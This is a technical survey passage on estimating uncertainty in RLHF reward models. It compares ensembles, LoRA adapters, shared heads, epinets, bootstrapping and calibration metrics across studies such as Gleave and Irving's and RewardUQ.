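The members of a pretrain ensemble differ from the start of pretraining, because each begins with different random weights and is trained on the text in a different order. Pretraining several models is too expensive for most developers. Meta pretrained the 7-billion-weight version of Llama on about a trillion tokens, or word fragments. Fine-tuning it on 300,000 comparisons of 1,000 tokens each takes 0.3 billion, about three thousand times fewer. Pretrain ensembles are therefore rare, although Eisenstein and colleagues found them more effective than finetune ensembles.

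Every member of a finetune ensemble starts from the same pretrained backbone. Only the head has random starting weights, 4,096 of them in the example, and the rest of the randomness comes mainly from the order of the comparisons. This is much less randomness than in the usual deep ensembles for image classification, where every weight starts at random. Evidence that random starting weights produce enough variety in those networks does not necessarily apply to reward models.

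Using separately fine-tuned reward models together still takes a lot of memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, count $k(M+L)$ weights for $k$ members, where $M$ is the number of weights in the backbone and $L$ the number in a linear head. They could not run reinforcement learning with even three separate 7-billion-weight reward models, because all three had to be in memory during training.

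Ramé and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhang and colleagues, average the weights of several reward models instead of their outputs, which leaves only one model to store and run. For linear heads on one backbone, averaging the weights gives exactly the same reward as averaging the outputs. For whole networks, the two agree only if the members are similar enough. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights would then produce a different function. Starting the members from the same pretrained backbone helps keep their units aligned.

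Averaging the members' weights produces a single network that needs only one pass per response. Some of the members' individual errors cancel out, so the reward can be steadier. But the network gives only one reward per response, so there is no disagreement to show where the reward is unreliable.

### LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The standard recipe initializes $B$ to zero, so all members start with the unmodified backbone, and their backbones diverge only as training changes the adapters.

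The total is $M + kL + kA$ weights, where $A$ now stands for the size of one member's adapters. Training also needs less memory, since common optimizers store two extra numbers for every weight they train. But each member's adapters change the calculations inside the backbone, so each member needs its own pass and inference is no faster.

Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone did not turn a Llama model into a good reward model, so they trained in two stages. First, they fine-tuned the whole backbone with three linear heads on one set of comparisons. Then they gave each member its own adapter and trained the adapters and heads on a second set. The members therefore share what the backbone learned in the first stage, including any mistakes that the adapters don't correct.

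When Zhang and colleagues used the ensembles for best-of-n with 50 to 200 samples, GPT-4 judged the responses from LoRA ensembles and separately fine-tuned ones to be the best. In reinforcement learning, LoRA ensembles did better than linear heads. On MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, LoRA ensembles scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and linear heads 4.20 ± 0.10, so the difference could be noise. All these experiments used the members' average reward, so they suggest that LoRA ensembles have a good average but do not test their disagreement.

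### Several heads on one backbone

With linear heads, the members share the whole backbone, so the total falls to $M + kL$. One pass produces the embedding, and the extra heads add almost no computation. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared this design with a full ensemble in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They trained three linear heads together with a shared backbone of 1.3 billion weights, and they trained three separate reward models of the same size. For each ensemble, they optimized a policy against the lowest reward among its members and scored the results with a gold reward model of 6.7 billion weights.

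The two ensembles reached similar gold rewards. The three separate models each needed three epochs (passes through the data) to prevent overoptimization, while the shared model needed only one, so the shared design took roughly a ninth of the training compute. The experiment used one data set and three random seeds. It compared the quality of the optimized responses, which could be similar even if the three heads disagreed much less than the three separate models.

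In theory, linear heads that differ only in their random starting points should disagree little. With a fixed backbone and the usual penalty towards zero, fitting a linear head has exactly one solution, so all heads trained to convergence reach it, as in the regression example. The heads can differ only if training stops early, or if there is no penalty and the data don't determine the weights in every direction. If training stops early, the disagreement depends on the training schedule as well as on the data.

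Heads with hidden layers have many solutions, so their starting points matter more. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) put ten heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on a frozen backbone, Google's Gemini Nano. They also changed the penalty so that the heads would stay different from one another.

### The pull towards the initial weights

Their loss applies to any epistemic neural network, meaning a network with an extra random input $z$, the epistemic index. Each value of $z$ selects one plausible reward function $r_\theta(x,y \mid z)$. In an ensemble of ten heads, $z$ is a random whole number from 1 to 10 that selects a head. The loss is

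$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda\,\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+ \mid z) - r_\theta(x,y^- \mid z)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the vector of random initial weights. (The paper prints the norm without the square.) The second term is the usual cross-entropy loss, averaged over the heads. The first pulls each head towards its own starting weights instead of towards zero.

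This is the random-centre penalty from Lemma 3, with the initial weights as the prior draw. It keeps the heads different wherever the comparisons carry no information.

The pull has to weaken as more data is collected. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained on batches of 32 comparisons and set $\lambda = 32\lambda'/|\mathcal{D}|$, where $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of comparisons collected so far and $\lambda'$ is a constant. Each batch is a fraction $32/|\mathcal{D}|$ of the data, so the prior is given the same fraction of its full weight $\lambda'$. With a fixed $\lambda$, the prior would be as influential after 40,000 comparisons as after the first 32.

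This design departs from the exact recipe in two ways. It uses the random-weights version of the prior, which did worse than separate prior functions in the earlier exploration task by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer. Its loss also doesn't weight the comparisons randomly, so nearly all the disagreement has to come from the prior draws.

### Epinets

Ten heads give only ten possible reward functions. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, introduced a design that gives a continuous range of them. The epistemic index $z$ becomes a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and a small network called an epinet uses it to adjust the output of the main network. For a reward model, the formula is

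$$r(x,y \mid z) = \mu(x,y) + \big(h(\phi, z) + \alpha\, h^P(\phi, z)\big)^\top z.$$

Here $\mu$ is the ordinary reward and $\phi$ is the embedding of the prompt and response. The trainable network $h$ and the fixed random network $h^P$ each output a vector of the same length as $z$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the prior.

Suppose for simplicity that $h$ and $h^P$ depended only on the embedding. The reward would then be Gaussian, with variance equal to the squared length of the vector $h + \alpha h^P$. At the start of training, $h$ is close to zero, so the variance comes almost entirely from the random vector $\alpha h^P$. As with any randomized prior function, training then makes $h$ cancel $\alpha h^P$ only on text similar to the training data.

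Each $z$ defines a complete reward function, so a developer has to use the same $z$ to compare two responses. Training also scores both responses with the same $z$. It samples several values of $z$, computes the cross-entropy loss for each, and updates $h$ and the main network. A stop-gradient prevents the epinet's errors from changing the embedding. Osband and colleagues found that this made the trained models more reliable on new data.

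In linear regression with Gaussian noise, an epinet with suitable random priors and noisy targets has a distribution that provably converges to the true posterior as the length of $z$ grows.

They also tested the epinet on ImageNet, a large image classification data set. They froze a network trained for 90 epochs, added an epinet with 50 hidden units and a 30-number index, and trained the epinet for nine epochs. It outperformed an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks on a test of uncertainty, with fewer weights than two of those networks. Even running the epinet on a thousand values of $z$ per image added less than half the computation of the main network.

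However, the 100 networks had random starting points but no prior functions, and the epinet had both. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the priors rather than the architecture. In a smaller test on synthetic data, Osband and colleagues included an ensemble with prior functions, and the epinet still gave better results for the compute it used. The epinet's performance depended on the scale of its prior, and on ImageNet it fell quickly when the scale was too large.

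### What a shared embedding hides

Heads on one backbone have a limit that no amount of randomness in the heads can remove. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the embedding of a prompt and response, and $h_k$ for member $k$'s head. If two responses have the same embedding, then

$$r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y') = h_k(\phi(x,y)) - h_k(\phi(x,y')) = 0 \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Every member predicts a preference of 0.5, so all the uncertainty appears aleatoric, as it did for the two birthday greetings. But here one response could be a correct proof and the other could contain a sign error. Bootstrapping the heads, adding more of them or giving them random priors changes $h_k$, but the equation still holds. More labels for this pair would not help either, because no head can separate the two responses.

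Exact matches should be rare, but near matches cause almost the same problem. For linear heads with weights $w_k$, the gap between the two rewards is $w_k^\top\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the embeddings. If the weights have standard deviation $s$ across members in every direction, the gap has standard deviation $s\|\delta\|$. Suppose two essays on different topics have embeddings 10 units apart, while the correct and incorrect proofs are 0.1 apart. The heads then disagree a hundred times less about the proofs, even if people care about correctness and the labels contain no evidence on it.

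The limit is permanent if the backbone is frozen. A backbone trained together with the heads, as in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, can learn to separate the proofs, but at any moment the heads still share one embedding and cannot disagree about what it omits. LoRA adapters avoid the strict limit because each member has its own embedding $\phi_k$. But all the members start from the same backbone, so they may all fail to represent the same distinction.

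An epinet that uses only the embedding has the same limit. The ImageNet version avoids it by adding small random prior networks that take the original image as input, so two images with the same embedding can receive different random adjustments. A reward model could do the same with a small random network that takes the text itself as input.

That repair has its own drawback. The trainable part still depends only on the embedding, so it cannot learn to cancel a difference between two inputs with the same embedding. The resulting disagreement would correctly indicate that the model cannot distinguish the two responses, but even thousands of labels on that exact pair would not reduce it unless the backbone changed too.

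Dwaracherla and colleagues acknowledge that using only heads limits their Gemini reward models. They expect training more of the backbone to improve performance, but leave open how best to represent uncertainty when doing so.

### Is random initialization enough?

The members of many deep ensembles differ only in their starting weights and data order. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the uncertainty in such an ensemble comes only from the randomness of training. This uncertainty omits the chance that a different sample of data would have led to a different answer, which the bootstrap estimates.

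Experiments have given bootstrapping a poor reputation in deep learning. A common explanation for the poor results is that each member effectively trains on less data, because a resample of a large data set contains only about 63 percent of the original examples. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for this in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* and still found no benefit over simpler ensembles.

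Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) ran their own comparison in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*. They object that the earlier study used small ensembles on problems with little label noise and scored only marginal predictions, which concern one label at a time. A marginal score treats the greetings and the proofs alike, since both average 0.5.

Joint predictions, which cover several labels at once, distinguish the greetings from the proofs. If two people independently judge the greetings, the chance that both prefer the first is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. For the proofs, half the members give $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and half give $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so the average is 0.41. One label for the proofs therefore helps predict the next. Osband and colleagues prove that a model with nearly perfect marginal predictions can still lead to decisions no better than random guesses, and that good joint predictions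 guarantee good decisions.

The 2022 comparison scored both kinds of prediction for three ensembles. The first used only random starting points, the second added prior functions, and the third added both prior functions and bootstrapping.

| Test | Members | Prior functions | Bootstrapping as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, networks with two layers of 50 units | 100 | Much better joint predictions | No further gain if the prior is tuned for each problem; better with one setting for all |
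| Same, with a quarter of one class's labels flipped | 100 | Much better joint predictions | Further gain |
| CIFAR-10 images, convolutional networks | 10 or 100 | Better joint predictions | No gain |
| CIFAR-10, with a quarter of the labels wrong in five of ten classes | 10 | Little or no gain | Clear gain if each member keeps 75 or 90 percent of the data |

On the synthetic data, no ensemble had measurably better marginal predictions than a single network. With few training examples, the joint predictions of the ensemble without priors were close to random guessing. The results support using prior functions where data are scarce and bootstrapping where some labels are noisier than others. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) similarly found that accounting for the limited amount of data improved confidence intervals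 for regression.

### Why uneven data make bootstrapping useful

A linear regression with two weights explains the pattern. Each weight has prior variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the data contain 99 observations of the first feature and none of the second. The table gives the variance of each weight across members.

| Source of randomness | Weight with 99 observations | Weight with none |
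|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.01 | 1 |
| Prior draws with variance 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Prior draws with variance 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Prior draws with variance 50.5 | 0.005 | 50.5 |
| Prior draws with variance 1, and noisy targets | 0.01 | 1 |

With the correct prior alone, the variance of the well-observed weight is a hundred times too small. Increasing the prior's variance to 100 corrects this but makes the other weight's variance a hundred times too large. If both weights had 99 observations, a single prior with a larger variance would correct both. This is why a tuned prior can replace bootstrapping when the data are spread evenly across the weights.

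Theorem 1 in the 2022 paper generalizes this. Let $T$ be the number of observations and $\gamma_i$ the signal-to-noise ratio in direction $i$, which is large if the inputs vary a lot in that direction and the labels there are reliable. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the average over all $d$ directions. If an ensemble has the correct posterior mean but randomizes only the prior, its expected KL divergence from the true posterior is at least

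$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\frac{1+T\bar\gamma}{1+T\gamma_i}.$$

The bound is zero when all the ratios are equal and grows as they become more uneven. In the example, the ratios are 1 and 0, and the bound is 1.62. The best prior variance, 50.5, attains this bound but still understates one variance by half and overstates the other fiftyfold.

Preference data are probably uneven in this way, with many more labels for some kinds of prompts than for others and more agreement on some comparisons than on others. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained a simulator of human choices on real preference data. Two independent labels it generated for the same pair agreed 62 percent of the time on average, against 50 percent for coin flips, and the rate varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Image labels are far more consistent, so the negative result by Nixon and colleagues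 is weak evidence against bootstrapping reward models.

The amount of reweighting is harder to choose. If each member keeps a fraction $p$ of the data and weights it by $1/p$, the weights have variance $(1-p)/p$. The large-sample theory requires a variance of 1, which means keeping half the data. In the CIFAR-10 test with wrong labels, keeping 90 percent worked well, although the variance was only 0.11. On the original labels, keeping half made even the marginal predictions worse. With ten members and a large network, the harm from losing training data can outweigh the benefit of a more accurate spread. The 2022 study did not test exponential weights, which avoid that loss.

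### Evidence from language models

The experiments that isolate each source of randomness used image classifiers and small synthetic networks, trained from random starting weights. Osband, who co-wrote the 2022 comparison, also helped invent randomized prior functions. Model size may matter too, since Kirsch (2024) reports in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that epistemic uncertainty collapses as models become more complex.

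Tests on language models compare complete designs instead. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) added an epinet to BERT, a language model with just over 100 million weights, and used its uncertainty to select training examples for text classification. With about half the labels, the combined model matched the accuracy of ordinary training. Ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed but required more computation. The same epinet did much worse with randomly selected examples, so the gain came from its uncertainty estimates and not just from the extra network.

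For reward models, the closest evidence comes from the ten heads on Gemini Nano. After 40,000 simulated comparisons, their marginal predictions were about as good as a single head's, and their joint predictions were much better. Using more than around ten heads brought little further benefit in choosing which responses to compare. The single head was regularized towards zero, while each of the ten was regularized towards its own random starting point, so the experiment does not separate the effect of this change in regularization from the effect of having ten heads.

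## Are the uncertainty estimates calibrated?

An ensemble's uncertainty estimates can fail in three ways. The pooled probability, the average of the members' preference probabilities, may not match how often people choose the first response. The bounds a developer builds around the pooled probability may not contain the true probability. The members may also disagree no more on the comparisons they get wrong than on those they get right. Each failure has its own measure, and an ensemble can do well on one and badly on another.

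### Measuring the pooled probability

Researchers usually check probabilities with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $n$ comparisons into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by predicted probability. In each bin, they compare the average prediction $\bar p_m$ with the fraction $f_m$ of comparisons that the first response won:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|f_m - \bar p_m\big|.$$

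Suppose the predictions average 0.6 in a bin of 60 comparisons and 0.9 in a bin of 40. If the first response wins 33 of the 60 (55 percent) and 32 of the 40 (80 percent), the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$.

Preference data sets usually list the chosen response first. The first response then wins every time, so even perfect probabilities look much too low. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering each comparison twice, once in each order. Exactly half of the entries are then wins, so a model that outputs 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of zero, even though its probabilities give no information about which response is better.

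ECE also depends on how researchers turn rewards into probabilities. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) rescales the reward gaps so that the largest one in the test set corresponds to a probability of 0.99, and reports an ECE of 0.48 for a five-member ensemble with 70 percent accuracy. A model with the same accuracy and a confidence barely above 0.5 on every pair would have an ECE of only about 0.20. The high figure therefore probably reflects how it was calculated more than the quality of the ensemble, and it is not comparable with the ECE values in other papers.

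### Measuring the bounds

*RewardUQ* builds bounds from the members' mean reward $r$ and standard deviation $u$. Each response's reward lies between $r - \beta u$ and $r + \beta u$, where $\beta$ is a constant that the researchers set by hand. The bounds on the preference probability combine the extremes:

$$p_{\text{low}} = \sigma\big((r - \beta u) - (r' + \beta u')\big), \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \sigma\big((r + \beta u) - (r' - \beta u')\big).$$

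For rewards of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, setting $\beta = 2$ gives intervals of 0.6 to 1.4 and −0.4 to 0.4. The predicted preference is 0.73, with bounds of 0.55 and 0.86.

The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) uses bins again, but counts an error only when a bound is on the wrong side of the observed frequency:

$$\text{EBCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(\bar p_{\text{low},m} - f_m,\; 0\big).$$

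A bin where the lower bounds average 0.70 and the first response wins 65 percent of the time contributes 0.05 times its share of the data. If the lower bounds average 0.30 instead, the bin contributes nothing. Lower bounds are enough for the formula because reversing a pair turns its lower bound into an upper one.

Bounds of 0 and 1 on every comparison have an EBCE of zero, even though they are uninformative. Researchers in other fields guard against this by also measuring width. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports the average width of its bands alongside the share of outcomes inside them. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) mainly uses the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards both accurate frequencies and narrow predictions.

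### Measuring whether disagreement follows error

Researchers can test whether disagreement is higher where the model's error is larger by computing Spearman's rank correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 if ranking the comparisons by disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by error, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Error here means the distance between the pooled probability and the true probability, which cannot be determined from a single human label.

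Rank correlation does not measure scale. Dividing every member's deviation from the mean by ten leaves the order of the comparisons unchanged but makes the bounds ten times narrower. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) describes an ensemble of independently trained networks that predicted a robot's behaviour. At 100 steps ahead, the interval within one standard deviation of the prediction should have contained 68 percent of the outcomes but contained only 15 percent. An ensemble whose members shared part of their network was about twice as overconfident.

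Even perfect uncertainty estimates would not have a correlation of 1 with error size, because they give only the typical size of an error, and any particular error may be small by luck. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on half of the comparisons and 0.10 on the other half, and an ensemble's disagreement matches these values exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error size is then only 0.35. It rises to 0.60 if the larger standard deviation is 0.20. A low correlation can therefore mean either that the estimates are poor or that the true uncertainty varies little between comparisons.

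### The first test on language reward models

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested both the pooled probabilities and the disagreement. They started from small versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion weights. For each ensemble member, they replaced the last layer with a random linear head and fine-tuned the whole network. This finetune ensemble used double-or-nothing bootstrapping and no random priors.

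The data were people's choices between automatically written summaries. The training set had 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and a test set had another 50,719. A second test set had 2,284 comparisons of summaries of news articles, to test the models on unfamiliar text.

The pooled probabilities were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving sorted them into ten bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the more likely winner, and found that the accuracy in each bin was close to the confidence. Calibration improved with more weights and more data. But the 417-million-weight model agreed with the human labels on only 62 percent of the Reddit test comparisons, so to be well calibrated its confidence also had to average about 62 percent, with many predictions not far from 50 percent.

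### Four ways to choose labels

Gleave and Irving then tried active learning, in which the model helps choose its own training data. This could save a lot of labour, since they estimate that labelling 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each takes over four years of full-time work.

They gave the 417-million-weight model a budget of 4,096 labels from the existing data set. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human choice for only one of them. They compared four rules for picking that one:

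- **Random:** pick any of the 16.
- **Least confident:** pick the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 0.5.
- **Thompson sampling:** choose an ensemble member at random and pick the comparison with the highest reward according to that member.
- **Variance:** pick the comparison on which the members' probabilities vary the most.

Over five training runs, no rule produced a significantly more accurate model than random selection did. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on the news summaries.

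Gleave and Irving have a plausible explanation for the failure of the least-confident rule. People disagree about some pairs of summaries far more than others, so the rule selects pairs like the two birthday greetings, where another label adds little information. The variance rule should avoid this problem, because the ensemble members can all predict a nearly even split for such a pair. Its failure was more surprising, since Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that a similar rule helped in about three quarters of their robotics simulations and Atari games.

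The set-up may also have understated the benefit, because the rules could choose only among existing pairs, while a developer could generate more informative ones. Later experiments that generate responses and then choose among them, such as those by Dwaracherla and colleagues on Gemini Nano, have had more favourable results.

### An oracle with known label noise

The variance rule's failure had three possible causes: the ensemble members' disagreement was a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the rule used a good estimate badly, or all the comparisons were about equally informative. To test the estimate on its own, Gleave and Irving needed to know the true preference probabilities.

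To create a setting with known label probabilities, the researchers trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons and used it as an oracle. They drew new labels at random from the oracle's probabilities, so a summary with an oracle probability of 0.7 had a 70 percent chance of being labeled the winner. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the relabeled data. For each comparison, they measured an ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its pooled prediction and the oracle's, and its disagreement as the variance of its members' probabilities.

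The rank correlation between error and disagreement was 0.36 at best. Gleave and Irving square this figure and conclude that disagreement explains at most 13 percent of the variance in error. (Strictly, the 13 percent refers to the variance of the ranks.) They varied three features of the ensemble:

| Change | Effect on the correlation |
|---|---|
| From 3 to 42 members | Rose from 0.25 to 0.36 |
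| From 117 million to 1.3 billion weights | Rose modestly |
| Adding bootstrapping | Slightly higher on average, but not statistically significant |

Part of the gain from extra members must come from measuring the variance more precisely. The formula that gave a relative error of 71 percent for a variance estimated from five draws gives 100 percent for three members and 22 percent for 42. Gleave and Irving extrapolate from their curve that thousands of members might be enough. That seems optimistic, because the variance estimate is already fairly precise with 42 members, and adding more of the same kind would make it more precise without introducing new sources of disagreement.

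Gleave and Irving attribute the weak correlation to the shared pretrained model, which probably kept the ensemble members too similar. They suggest that staying close to the pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed but also removes the diversity that the uncertainty estimates depend on. They recommend pretraining several smaller models or building uncertainty into pretraining, but tested neither. Their explanation therefore remains a conjecture, although the better results of Eisenstein and colleagues' pretrain ensembles are consistent with it.

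According to the calculation with perfect estimates, an ideal ensemble would also achieve a correlation of about 0.36 if the true uncertainty varied only twofold between comparisons. Active learning would then have little to gain, because no comparison would be much more informative than another. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that summarization is a narrow task on which random selection may be hard to beat, and they propose estimating the best result that any selection rule could achieve. Without that figure, their experiment shows that these ensembles were of little use for this data set, but it does not fully distinguish bad estimates from a task on which the true uncertainty varies little.

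### Four methods on the same data

Gleave and Irving tested one kind of ensemble on models that are small by current standards. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four methods on much larger ones:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Backbone | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units | Frozen | 32 billion |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters of rank 16, each with a linear head | Modified by each adapter | 4 billion |
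| Dropout | 20 random dropout masks before the final layer | Fine-tuned | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | A formula for the uncertainty in one linear head | Frozen | 32 billion |

The first two use the pull towards initial weights and can also use the penalty on the sum of rewards. The dropout method fine-tunes a language model directly on the comparisons, a procedure called direct preference optimization. Instead of using a separate reward head, it derives each response's reward from how much the fine-tuning raised that response's probability.

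The Bayesian linear head is a Laplace approximation. Let $\phi$ be a response's embedding and $\delta_i$ the difference between the two embeddings in training comparison $i$. The uncertainty in the response's reward is

$$u = \sqrt{\phi^\top H^{-1} \phi}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i \delta_i \delta_i^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ is large in directions along which many training pairs differed, so the uncertainty is small for embeddings in those directions. One pass through the backbone gives both the reward and its uncertainty.

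This version of $H$ simplifies the exact Hessian, which multiplies each term in the sum by $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for that comparison. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting this factor, because it changes with every update of the head and would require recalculating the whole sum. The factor is never more than a quarter, so omitting it at least halves the standard deviation in directions where the data outweigh the prior. *RewardUQ* also sets $\beta$ to 0.5 for this method, compared with 2 for the head ensemble and dropout. The final bounds in those directions therefore extend at most a quarter of the exact Laplace standard deviation on each side, a width chosen for practical reasons rather than derived from the posterior.

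All four methods start from Qwen3, a family of general-purpose language models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The researchers also start from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion weights already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers train on three data sets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork's data set (about 77,000) and the Tulu 3 data set (about 273,000). They test every model on RewardBench.

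### The ranking score

*RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two responses' reward intervals do not overlap. The rewards of 1 and 0 in the earlier example give a confident prediction, because the lower end of the first interval (0.6) is above the upper end of the second (0.4). If the standard deviations were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the intervals would overlap and the prediction would not be confident.

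The confident-true (CT) rate is the share of all comparisons on which the model is both confident and right. The confident-false (CF) rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score combines them with the win rate $w$, which is the model's overall accuracy:

$$\text{RS}_{0.2} = \frac{\text{CT}}{w + 0.2\,(1-w)} - \frac{\text{CF}}{(1-w) + 0.2\,w}.$$

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 comparisons, and is confident on 40 of those 80 and on 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is

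$$\frac{0.40}{0.84} - \frac{0.04}{0.36} = 0.48 - 0.11 = 0.37.$$

Changing only the width of the bounds changes the score. The table shows this for illustrative cases in which the model's accuracy stays at 80 percent.

| Bounds | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 on every pair | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Wide | 40 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 0.37 |
| Narrower | 70 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 0.50 |
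| Zero width | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0.40 |

The score corrects the main weakness of EBCE, since bounds from 0 to 1 get a score of zero. But the model with zero-width bounds, which has no uncertainty estimate, scores higher than the cautious model, whose confident predictions are right 91 percent of the time. Raising accuracy from 80 to 90 percent also lifts the score of a model with zero-width bounds from 0.40 to 0.62, a larger gain than the best bounds in the table provide. An accurate reward model can therefore score high even with mediocre uncertainty estimates.

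### Which method did best?

Of the four methods, the Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. So a single head that computes its uncertainty with a formula generally did better than 20 separate heads on the same frozen backbone. This does not show that the formula estimates the posterior better, because the comparison was between complete methods, each with its own hand-set width for the bounds.

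The starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from a Skywork reward model instead of a general-purpose model helped the two frozen-backbone methods most. On general-purpose backbones, both did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which can adapt the backbone to the task. This fits the limit that a shared embedding imposes. Starting from Skywork raised both the win rate and the confident-true rate, and *RewardUQ* concludes that the better scores came from more than accuracy. It adds that most earlier work started from general-purpose models and could have gained from a different choice.

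Increasing model size brought diminishing returns. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, because the confident-true rate rose faster with size than the confident-false rate fell. The small 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model instead gave probabilities that clustered around 0.5, and its few confident predictions were slightly too confident.

*RewardUQ* reports low calibration errors overall, with an ECE below 0.10 and an EBCE below 0.04 across configurations. Within that range, the head ensemble's EBCE rose sharply at 32 billion parameters on the general-purpose backbone, meaning its bounds were too narrow more often. The researchers suspect overfitting. The jump affected only one method at one size, so it is a reason for caution about large head ensembles but not evidence of a trend.

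The best settings for the head ensemble are weak evidence that disagreement falls as models grow. The researchers tried three strengths for the pull towards initial weights: 0, 0.1 and 1. For the general-purpose models, the chosen strength appears to rise with size, from 0 for the two smallest to 0.1 for the middle two and 1 for the two largest. Larger models may need a stronger pull to keep their heads different. A strength of 1 did not prevent the jump in bound error at 32 billion weights, but it was the highest value tried, and a higher one might have worked better. The Skywork models show no such pattern, with values of 0.1, 1 and 0.1 for the three smallest, and the choices rest on a single validation set of about 1,000 comparisons.

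### How much do low calibration errors prove?

The low calibration errors in *RewardUQ* partly result from selection. Before ranking each method's settings, *RewardUQ* filtered them by calibration error on the UltraFeedback validation set, with thresholds of 0.05 for ECE and 0.01 for EBCE. Models chosen for good calibration on one data set tend to be reasonably calibrated on another.

The result is still informative despite the thresholds, because RewardBench contains different prompts and responses. The reported limits on RewardBench are twice as high for ECE and four times as high for EBCE, so some calibration was lost on the new data. The ECE threshold was not especially lenient, since with 1,000 comparisons in ten equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 0.03 by chance.

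Low bound errors are less impressive because the bounds are wide by construction. The bounds on a preference combine the top of one response's interval with the bottom of the other's. With $\beta = 2$ and the same standard deviation $u$ for both responses, they allow the reward gap to move by $4u$ in either direction. If the members' deviations on the two responses are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is only $1.4u$, so the bounds are 2.8 standard deviations from the centre and should hold more than 99 percent of the time. If the members differ mainly by an offset that both responses share, the bounds are even wider relative to the gap's standard deviation. With such wide bounds, a head ensemble can exceed even a small EBCE only if its members disagree far too little on many comparisons.

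Averaging within bins can also hide errors. Suppose a model outputs 0.7 for 200 comparisons, half with a true probability of 0.5 and half with 0.9. The first response wins about 70 percent of them, so the ECE is close to zero although every prediction is off by 0.2. A lower bound of 0.6 would also pass, even though it is too high for half of the comparisons. Gleave and Irving's oracle test can detect this kind of error because it uses the true probability for each comparison. *RewardUQ* has no equivalent test.

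RewardBench's labels also do not record how many people would agree with the benchmark's choice of the accepted response. If 60 percent of people agreed with that choice on each of 100 pairs, a model that correctly output a probability of 0.6 for all of them would appear badly underconfident, because the benchmark's choice is counted as correct every time. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people rate cyberbullying, cites an argument from 2022 that ECE is unsound when people disagree. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that such disagreement is often reproducible and reflects real differences in interpretation. Measuring this disagreement would require several people's judgements of each pair.

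The same loss of information affects training. Hahami and colleagues point out that a pair of responses that splits people 51 to 49 can receive the same label as one that splits them 99 to 1. Averaging over many similar pairs recovers the difference if each label is one randomly chosen person's choice, but not if each label is the majority's choice. Hahami and colleagues recommend training on graded labels, which an AI judge can supply by stating its confidence. An AI judge already supplies the labels in UltraFeedback, the data set that *RewardUQ* uses to choose its settings, so those settings reflect calibration to an AI system's preferences and not directly to people's.

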